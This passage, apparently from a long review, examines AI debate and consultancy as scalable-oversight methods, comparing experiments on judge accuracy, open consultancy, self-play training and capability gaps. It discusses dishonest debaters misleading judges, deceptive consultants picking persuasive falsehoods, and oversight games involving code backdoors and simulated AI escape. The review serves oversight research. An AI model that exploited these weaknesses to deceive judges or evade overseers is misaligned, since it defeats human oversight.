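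The 70B judge may have succeeded without any checks because the dishonest debaters did not lie very ambitiously. If so, its success need not contradict Khan and colleagues' warning about invented stories. In the published debate about the blockade, the liar conceded that the state's iron output had eventually exceeded its earlier bronze output and argued only that the change had been costly, so the judge received the main facts undisputed. The experiment also never tested the judge without a debate, so it can't rule out that the judge guessed some answers from their wording.

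### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate's advantage also depends on the baseline. The usual baselines are a judge who answers alone and consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to both baselines. The first gives the judge less information than debate does. It argues that comparing debate with the second shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues also concede that the random assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

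*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a stronger form of consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend and developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Suppose the judge would give a 70% probability to the best honest case and 60% to the best dishonest one. In ordinary consultancy, the judge believes whichever case the expert presents and is right half the time. In open consultancy, the expert gets a higher reward for arguing for the truth, even if it would prefer to deceive. Roger would then take the expert's choice as the final answer, without consulting the judge again.

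In another of Roger's examples, which involves quotes, the judge reads only Spanish, few of the texts are in Spanish, and the expert does not know this. In a debate, the judge usually cannot read either side's evidence and has to guess. An open consultant still does best by defending the truth every time, in case the judge can read the quote. Roger was 70% confident that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY.

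One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments replied to Roger's post that the random assignment was meant to give debate and consultancy the same starting point, not to be a practical way to get answers. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always agreeing, without supervising the consultant at all. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model also picks the answer it expects to win with. Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a baseline for studying how debate works, but not for deciding how best to use an untrusted expert.

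Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make a similar point about blind agreement. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would outscore most forms of oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying. Their *agent score difference* is

log(p₁) − log(p₂),

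where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent argues for that one. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. In a trial with 100 mathematics questions, where some of the agents had a calculator and the judge did not, debate scored highest. Consultancy scored below the judge alone, which suggests that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

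A simpler version of this measure is the difference between how often judges side with honest and dishonest speakers. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges believed honest human consultants about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. In debates, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a difference of 68 points. When right and wrong answers are argued equally often, this difference always equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 100 points. Accuracy under random assignment therefore measures how strongly a procedure rewards honesty, which is what matters for training, but it does not predict how often a user would get the right answer from a consultant that is usually honest.

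The rewards also determine whether Roger's alternative is safe. Akbir Khan, the lead author of the persuasiveness study, doubts that the honest case is always more convincing when the judge hears only one side. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge can compare them. If the false argument is more convincing by itself, a deceptive open consultant will choose it every time, whereas a consultant assigned a side at random would argue for the truth half the time. Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably do worse than debate with very capable systems, but considered it an empirical question how capable they would have to be.

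Kenton and colleagues tried a version of open consultancy in which the consultant chose its answer but had no training in persuasion. The judge was as likely to believe the consultant when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. This is a bad sign for training, because the judge would reward mistakes as readily as correct answers. But Roger, commenting on these results, pointed out that they do not test whether a consultant trained to be convincing would find honesty the better strategy. Elasky and colleagues also used open consultancy as their baseline, with nothing hidden from the judge, and debate still beat it for three of their five pairs of models.

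Michael and colleagues defend the original version of consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Ordinary use of AI has a similar structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The two situations differ in how often the model is right and how often the person thinks it is.

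In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation directly. They gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time and told them the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of the 192 participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, and then everyone could talk to the model freely. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. An experiment in which the expert is wrong half the time cannot reveal this pattern, because people have no reason to defer to such an expert.

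*Double consultancy* gives the judge a case for each answer. This removes the main weakness of ordinary consultancy, since the judge always sees some evidence for the truth. According to Recchia and colleagues, it was the strongest baseline in a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues. Comparing it with debate helps show how much quotes contribute, because both procedures give the judge evidence for each answer. Any advantage that debate retains must therefore come from the opponents' responses to each other or from how each prepares for the other's attack.

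## Debates in which the judge sees everything

Khan and colleagues gave up on debates in which the judge could see the whole task after a few weeks of disappointing trials. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such debates alongside ones in which a text was hidden from the judge, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that argued in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model.

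In three tasks, the judge could not see the article: QuALITY, a version of GPQA, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In five other text tasks, the judge saw everything: MMLU, the ordinary GPQA, TruthfulQA, school mathematics problems and logic puzzles. For mathematics and logic, the judge chose between two worked solutions. A logic puzzle might state that Fae is a cat, list some rules about animals, and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. One solution contained correct reasoning from the rules, while the other had "is" and "is not" swapped. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

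With an article hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. With nothing hidden, the effect depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, article hidden | Debate compared with judge alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
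| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, so with nothing hidden there was no gap between judge and debaters. Of the other two judges, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini 1.0 Pro may not have gained at all. A p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence in a study that makes so many comparisons.

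Debate beat consultancy on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. But a judge who sees the whole task may do well alone, so debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge.

Part of the explanation may be that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so models have had less training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models as judges before concluding that debate cannot improve on the judge answering alone. Changing the set-up had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and choosing each argument from four drafts did not clearly help. Asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict made no difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the transcript.

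The judges' mistakes also differed from those in hidden-text debates, where judges usually failed because they never saw a decisive passage. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. The causes were more varied in 12 failed debates from TruthfulQA, half of which involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favor.

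### GPQA with and without an explanation

The two versions of GPQA come closest to a controlled comparison. In the ordinary version, the debaters and the judge all see the question and two answers. In the other, the debaters also get an expert's explanation of the right answer. They can quote it to the judge, who cannot otherwise see it, and a program checks the quotes.

A judge working alone sees the same material in both versions of GPQA, so if debate helps more in one of them, the difference should come from what the explanation gives the debaters. The version with the explanation belongs to the group of tasks on which debate helped three of the four judges, and the ordinary version belongs to the group with small gains or none. But Kenton and colleagues ran their significance tests on whole groups of tasks and did not test the two versions against each other, so the contrast between the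 groups does not measure the effect of hiding the explanation.

The hidden explanation also makes the debaters more knowledgeable about questions that were very hard for models of the time. Without it, even a debater with the right answer might be unable to show why it was right. Unlike a short story, which is usually neutral, the explanation supports one answer, so the dishonest debater has to argue against the only document available.

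A cleaner experiment would give the debaters the explanation in both conditions and show it to the judge in only one, although a judge who could read the explanation would have little need for a debate.

### When the model picks its side

In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer. A developer using debate in training would more often start with an answer the model itself had given. To study this case, the researchers introduced *open debate*, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would choose if asked directly, and the other must defend the alternative.

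For open debate, the researchers reused the existing debates and treated the debater defending the model's own choice as the protagonist. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched its own choice. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of image questions.

Judges sided with the model's choice no more often in open debate than in open consultancy, and sometimes less often. After a debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones, because the opponent talked them out of some correct answers.

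Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. On text tasks with nothing hidden, the model was right 84% of the time, so a one-point drop in a judge's accuracy on the right answers cancels a gain of about five points on the wrong ones. On these tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy. When the article was hidden, consultancy led to higher accuracy. A user who just wants an answer might reasonably prefer consultancy, but a developer using the verdicts as rewards has more reason to care about the wrong answers, since approving them teaches the model to repeat them.

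Open debate still forced one side to disagree, even when both copies of the model would have given the same answer. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, and Elasky and colleagues later tried something similar, using a critic that could agree.

### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Kenton and colleagues also tested Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. They used five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro writing four drafts per argument. Each side wrote only an opening statement, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged.

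All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. On tasks with a hidden article, stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, though the improvement was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' Elo ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who cannot see the article depend more on what debaters tell them. Selecting from four drafts, which is meant to imitate training, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly improve accuracy. This is a mildly bad sign for training.

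In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseer and the overseen system become more capable. They treated debate and three other forms of oversight as games, and gave each language model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. They compared these ratings with the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps.

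In the debate experiment by Engels and colleagues, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponents. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting past the judge. They found this promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. They expected debaters' ratings to stay flat as capability rose, since both sides of a debate improve together. But if stronger debaters helped judges find the truth, as Khan and colleagues reported, those ratings should have fallen. The experiment also compared better judges with worse ones, not judging with and without a debate, and more capable models know more answers to TruthfulQA anyway.

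Engels and colleagues also estimated the success of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to hold, so their formula multiplies the probabilities:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight succeeds when models form a chain, each overseeing a stronger one. Every link must hold, so a chain of three links that each hold 90% of the time succeeds 73% of the time. With the best number of links, and the most capable model 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for spotting back doors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape.

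Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas an overseer who plays the other games at random almost never wins. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing. It is also an extrapolation, since the models tested spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena. Each debate dataset had only 20 questions. The gap was not purely one of capability either, because the judges could not read the articles behind the QuALITY and BoolQ questions, though the TruthfulQA and logic questions had no articles.

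### A critic who can agree

In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

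The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. They scored judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving the label that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect", which penalises a judge that approves everything. If 74% of solutions were correct, such a judge would have 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 42%.

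| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
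| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

On the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right solutions about as often as before. A proposer's defence tended to make judges more willing to accept solutions in general. The critic gave them a specific reason to doubt a solution, such as an input on which the program fails or an example that contradicts the proposed rule for a grid.

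These objections are more like the hospital manager's missing idea than a missing passage. The judge had the program from the start, along with everything else needed to find the failing input. A judge who would never have found that input can still trace what the program does with it once someone names it. This is the best evidence so far that debate can supply ideas as well as facts, at least when the idea leads to a check the judge can do.

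Elasky and colleagues found that a pairing's success depended on whether the critic recognised right and wrong solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this did not distinguish the successful pairings.

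The judges' behaviour followed the same division. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the successful pairings nearly always had, with or without a critic. Judges in the other two pairings did so less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony. This is in tension with Kenton and colleagues' finding that written reasoning did not help judges and sometimes hurt them. The 2026 judges may reason better, but the tasks and procedures also differ.

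Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations, because in both unsuccessful pairings the critic had no useful advantage and the judge stopped checking. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They also note that the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, which makes it hard to separate the critic's advantage from wider differences in capability.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not improve judges' verdicts. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Khan and colleagues had also found one round enough, but their one-round debates contained no refutation. Elasky and colleagues' critic had already read the solution, so its opening statement was a refutation, and further exchanges added nothing useful to it. The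 study measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful during training.

In the successful pairings, judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The judge is there in case the critic cannot be trusted, and this experiment did not test that case because no critic had been trained or told to mislead.

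### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant picked a statement, read one debate and then picked again.

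Among people who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancy, where people questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. These percentages are consistent with 80 people in consultancy and 92 who read debates, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If its members had forgotten their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points on average. The group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing for a group of that size.

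Two further groups, who read debates in the same way before discussing the question with others, make the result more convincing. After reading, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was significant by itself. The percentages appear to represent 127 and 105 people. If so, accuracy across all three groups rose about ten points, from about 48%, which is close to chance, to 59%, which is unlikely to be luck.

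Confidence carried some information too. Among people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The table shows models that received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
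| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not weaker models. But the people knew almost nothing about the topics and had much to gain from a debate, while most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could lower their accuracy more than raise it. Valentine had suspected the same problem in Khan and colleagues' early trials.

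Gemma 3 4B had the most room to improve of these models but did worst, with its accuracy falling to about chance. Gemma 7B had also lost accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' debates where the judge could see the whole task. A small model that reads two fluent arguments, one of them false, may give up correct answers it would have reached alone.

### Letting the experts settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects to hiding texts from the judge, calling information asymmetry "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". It proposes replacing debate with a procedure in which two expert models try to agree. In each of up to five turns, each expert looks for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

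The researchers tested it on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The two pairs of experts were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The experts first answered independently, and the researchers kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one expert in the pair was right.

Averaged over all combinations, judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after double consultancy and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The increase from 19.6% to 49.2% may not be due to the debate itself, because a judge alone had to choose among all the options, while a judge who read a debate could choose between two answers, one of which was always right. Picking one of those two at random would give 50%.

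Accuracy varied widely around the average. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini judged 63.9% and 69.2% of questions correctly after debates between the two pairs of experts, whereas Gemma 3 4B judged 50.0% and 46.8% correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, both judges sided with the wrong expert more often than the right one. Judges were more accurate with double consultancy than with debate in eight of the twelve combinations of experts, judge and test, so experts' attacks on each other's cases often made the judge less accurate.

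Disagreement resolution did better than debate largely because the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted their answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, it scored 56.5%, worse than the 64.4% from always trusting Claude Sonnet 4. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, slightly better than the 64.9% from always trusting Kimi. Its advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges.

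Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith. When both experts settle on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, no opponent is left to warn the judge. The procedure may be a good way to combine honest experts, but it gives up the protection that debate is supposed to provide against a dishonest one.

### The test that Valentine proposed

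Elasky and colleagues' grid puzzles come closest to the test that Valentine proposed in 2024, which requires debate to raise a much weaker judge above its unaided score when the judge can see the whole task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many puzzles as its judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twice as many. Debate helped in both cases. The judges labelled a proposed solution instead of solving the puzzle, so the equivalent of an unaided score is their accuracy when they judged the solution without help from critics. The critics beat that score, and judges who read their critiques scored nearly as high as the critics, so debate passed the test by this measure.

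The size of the capability gap between debater and judge did not generally predict whether debate helped. Debate helped with the larger Qwen model, which solved programming problems at a rate only 8.5 percentage points above its judge's. It did not help with the gpt-oss pair, which had almost the same gap, or with the smaller Qwen pair, which had a wider gap of 13 points.

The other studies are less suitable as tests. Carro and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a much newer model and found no gain, but GPT-4o already scored 86% and had little room to improve. Jiang and colleagues' judges had plenty of room to improve, but narrowing the choice to two answers could account for their average gain. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues' judges gained little or nothing. Valentine's condition for thinking less of debate has therefore not clearly been met, and the case for thinking more of it rests mainly on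 three pairings of models.

### Obstacles to a direct comparison

Khan and colleagues reported a gain of 28 points for human judges, and Carro and colleagues reported 16. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller gain to removing the hidden text.

| Study | What the judge decides | Main comparison | Where the wrong answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Which of two answers is right | Judge without the story, and consultancy | A tempting option, assigned to a debater |
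| Kenton and colleagues | Which of two answers is right | Judge alone, and consultancy | Usually a random wrong option, assigned to a debater |
| Elasky and colleagues | Whether one solution is right | Judge hearing only the proposer | The proposer's own mistake |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two statements is true | The same judge before the debate | A false statement written by the researchers |
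| Jiang and colleagues | The answer to a multiple-choice question | Judge alone, and double consultancy | An expert model's own mistake |

The most important difference between hidden-text and visible tasks is the judge's baseline accuracy, before any debate. Even a capable judge starts near 50% when it can't see the story, but the same judge may start at 85% on a visible task. A judge weak enough to start near 50% on a visible task may be too weak to follow the arguments. Debate's smaller benefit on visible tasks may therefore partly reflect a shortage of suitable judges.

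The wrong answers also differ. A random wrong option is often easy to reject, whereas a strong model's own mistake is one that the model failed to catch. Only the hidden-text debates had a program that could verify evidence, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing much more capable systems would have anything like it.

Comparing experiments on the same measure can still be misleading. Performance gap recovered was about 62% for GPT-4-Turbo in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates. The same formula gives about 66% for debate when applied to Jiang and colleagues' averages, with the stronger expert's 64.6% as the ceiling. But in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, choosing between the two experts by coin flip would have scored slightly higher than debate.

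To isolate the effect of hiding the text, researchers would have to keep the questions, debaters and judge the same and change only what the judge can read. Kenton and colleagues gave judges either the article or a debate about it, but not both. Parrish and colleagues gave human judges both, and the arguments didn't help them, but those judges had only a few minutes to read.

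## Debaters assigned to lie and debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, researchers took an existing language model, told it which answer to defend and let it argue. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, and developers train them against each other until neither could win more often by arguing differently, a point called an *equilibrium*. The claim that honesty wins applies to debaters at equilibrium, and models that haven't been trained to debate may be far from it. If a judge does well with untrained debaters, this may be because the truth is easier to defend or because the model assigned the wrong answer hasn't learned to lie.

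The same doubt applies to human debaters, who may have overlooked lies that would have convinced the judge. Michael and colleagues thought that finding such lies, if they exist, might be practical only with skilled AI debaters trained hard to win.

### Debaters that concede

Developers train AI assistants to be honest, which is a handicap when they must defend a false answer in a debate. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they were assigned the wrong answer. On tests such as MMLU, a debater might construct a flawed solution to reach its assigned answer and then point out the flaw itself. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem on those tests. Concessions were rarer with QuALITY, which has long stories and tempting wrong answers, but they still depended on the wording of the prompt. One small change to the consultant's prompt led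 to concessions on a further 3% of questions.

When the dishonest debater concedes, the judge learns the answer without having to weigh the arguments. Suppose a judge cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and guesses whenever both sides argue. If the dishonest debater concedes in a fifth of debates, this judge will be right 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the dishonest debater always concedes, accuracy reaches 100%. Khan and colleagues point out that such a procedure would still be useless when neither an answer key nor the model can supply the correct answer. The judge would learn only the model's own answer, and a deceptive model would not concede.

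For this reason, they advise researchers to optimize debaters for Elo rating rather than for the judge's accuracy. A prompt that makes debaters concede when assigned to lie raises accuracy but lowers their rating, because every debater has to argue both sides of each question.

A debater that lies badly without conceding has a similar effect. Michael and colleagues' judges were right more often when GPT-4 was a lying consultant (87%) than when it was an honest one (74%), the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's honesty training was partly responsible, but acknowledge that better prompts might have made it a better liar. A judge's success against such a consultant is weak evidence that the judge would succeed against a system that deceives skilfully.

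Honesty training still affected the design of debates in 2026. Carro and colleagues thought that two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, might drift towards the same position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to a broader stance throughout. In one debate, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the false statement was that the policy concerned exploratory research rather than limits on an existing market. The debater defending it had to argue in line with the broader claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The rule kept the two positions distinct, but it committed the liar to a larger falsehood, which may be easier to refute.

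Assigning sides also ensures that one debater always has the right answer. In real use, both copies of a model might make the same mistake, leaving the judge no correct answer to choose. Open debate, in which one side defends the answer the model itself would give, is closer to real use in this respect. Training with assigned sides can make the model argue better for whatever answer it receives, but the model never gives an answer of its own, so the experiment cannot show whether its answers become more truthful. The first two training studies, which both used hidden stories, therefore measured the judge's accuracy.

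### Training the debaters and the judge together

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one of these studies. A version of Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of the two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. The judge, also based on Claude 2, gave each answer a score. The winning argument received the difference between the two scores as a reward, and the losing argument received an equal penalty.

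In the main version, the judge was also trained, on 1,586 questions, to predict the correct answer after reading the two arguments. Radhakrishnan trained a second judge on the same questions without the arguments, to check whether the first was learning something other than how to evaluate a debate. The table shows both judges' accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
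|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge without arguments did not improve, so practice with the answer key was not enough by itself. The judge with arguments seems to have become better at evaluating them, and its lead grew from about 6 points to almost 11.

The judge accuracies of 73.1% and 77.7% are each averages over all versions of the debater, from the weakest to the strongest. Only the judge differs between them, so the increase does not show that better debaters made the judge more accurate. Later versions of the debater did beat earlier ones, and choosing the best of several drafts made them more persuasive. But when Radhakrishnan compared the judge's accuracy with the debaters' ratings, he found no strong relationship, which he thought probably reflected the limits of the models at the time.

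The verdicts improved because researchers trained the judge on correct answers, which would not exist for the questions that debate is meant to settle. To get around this, Radhakrishnan proposed training a judge on several tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to see whether the judge's skill carried over. That would take many more tasks than one set of reading questions, and Radhakrishnan considered the shortage of tasks the biggest obstacle to further progress.

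### Self-play with a fixed judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained only the debaters, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from them. The debates were again about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before training any debaters, they fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Without this step, the judge was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were wrong in half of the sessions. They never trained the judge on arguments from the new debaters.

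The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, in a version that could read a whole story. It first learned to imitate transcripts by human and GPT-4 debaters. It then trained by *self-play*, in which a model competes against a copy of itself:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question over two turns. The researchers pick one side at random as the side to train.
2. On its first turn, that side writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. On its second turn, it again writes two alternatives in each branch, so that one debate has four possible endings.
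3. The judge reads all four endings and states how confident it is in that side's answer. A second speech is worth the judge's confidence at the end of its branch. A first speech is worth the average of the two endings that follow from it.
4. This produces three pairs of speeches, one from the first turn and two from the second. The model trains to make the better speech in each pair more likely.

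The last step is a variant of *direct preference optimization*, a method that normally uses only the fact that one response was better than another. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If two speeches have values r₁ and r₂, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is about 80%. If the confidences are 60% and 58%, the target is about 53%, so the model learns little from a near tie.

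No step of the training used the answer key. The first round used 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The improved model then produced another 7,512 pairs, and the researchers combined both sets and retrained from the imitation stage.

The fully trained model beat the imitation-only version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones (p < 0.000001). The judge sided with similarly trained consultants in about half of sessions, up from 36%, but its accuracy with them did not clearly change.

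Part of the gain may come from the judge seeing more evidence. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the untrained ones. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this result was barely significant. Of what the trained consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

The debaters' skills carried over to a new judge. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, decide the same contests. The debaters' win rates with GPT-4o and with the judge they had trained with had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

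The debaters in this experiment were a small model and the judge was a much more capable one, the reverse of the capability gap that such experiments are meant to represent. The debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debaters more useful to a judge who lacks information, but not that it would help a judge oversee a more capable system. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text "may not be the best proxy" for a gap in reasoning ability.

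### Double consultancy and the value of rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy to separate the parts of its advantage. The accuracy figures are averages over the whole course of training.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
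| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, from debaters who can respond to each other | 77% |

Ensembled consultancy helps a judge who is too trusting. Suppose the judge gives an honest consultant's answer a probability of 80% and, in a separate session, gives a dishonest consultant's answer 65%, leaving 35% for the right answer. A judge who heard only the dishonest consultant would choose wrongly. Averaging the two sessions gives the right answer 57.5%, which is above half because the judge found the honest case more convincing.

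In double consultancy, the judge can compare the two cases, but neither consultant sees what the other has written. It is therefore a debate without rebuttals, and it closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Rebuttal might explain the other two points, but so might training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. In a further test, the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-turn debates, which is evidence against rebuttal as the explanation.

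The transcripts contained passages that looked like rebuttals. In one debate about why a family in a story is travelling together, one side said the family were missionaries and quoted a character's plan to have many children and build up a community. The other side said the family wanted money and quoted the grandfather's boast of a hundred million dollars. In the second turn, each accused the other of misinterpreting the quoted text. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that such exchanges affected the verdict. Either the debaters were poor at refuting each other, or the judge did not use their refutations.

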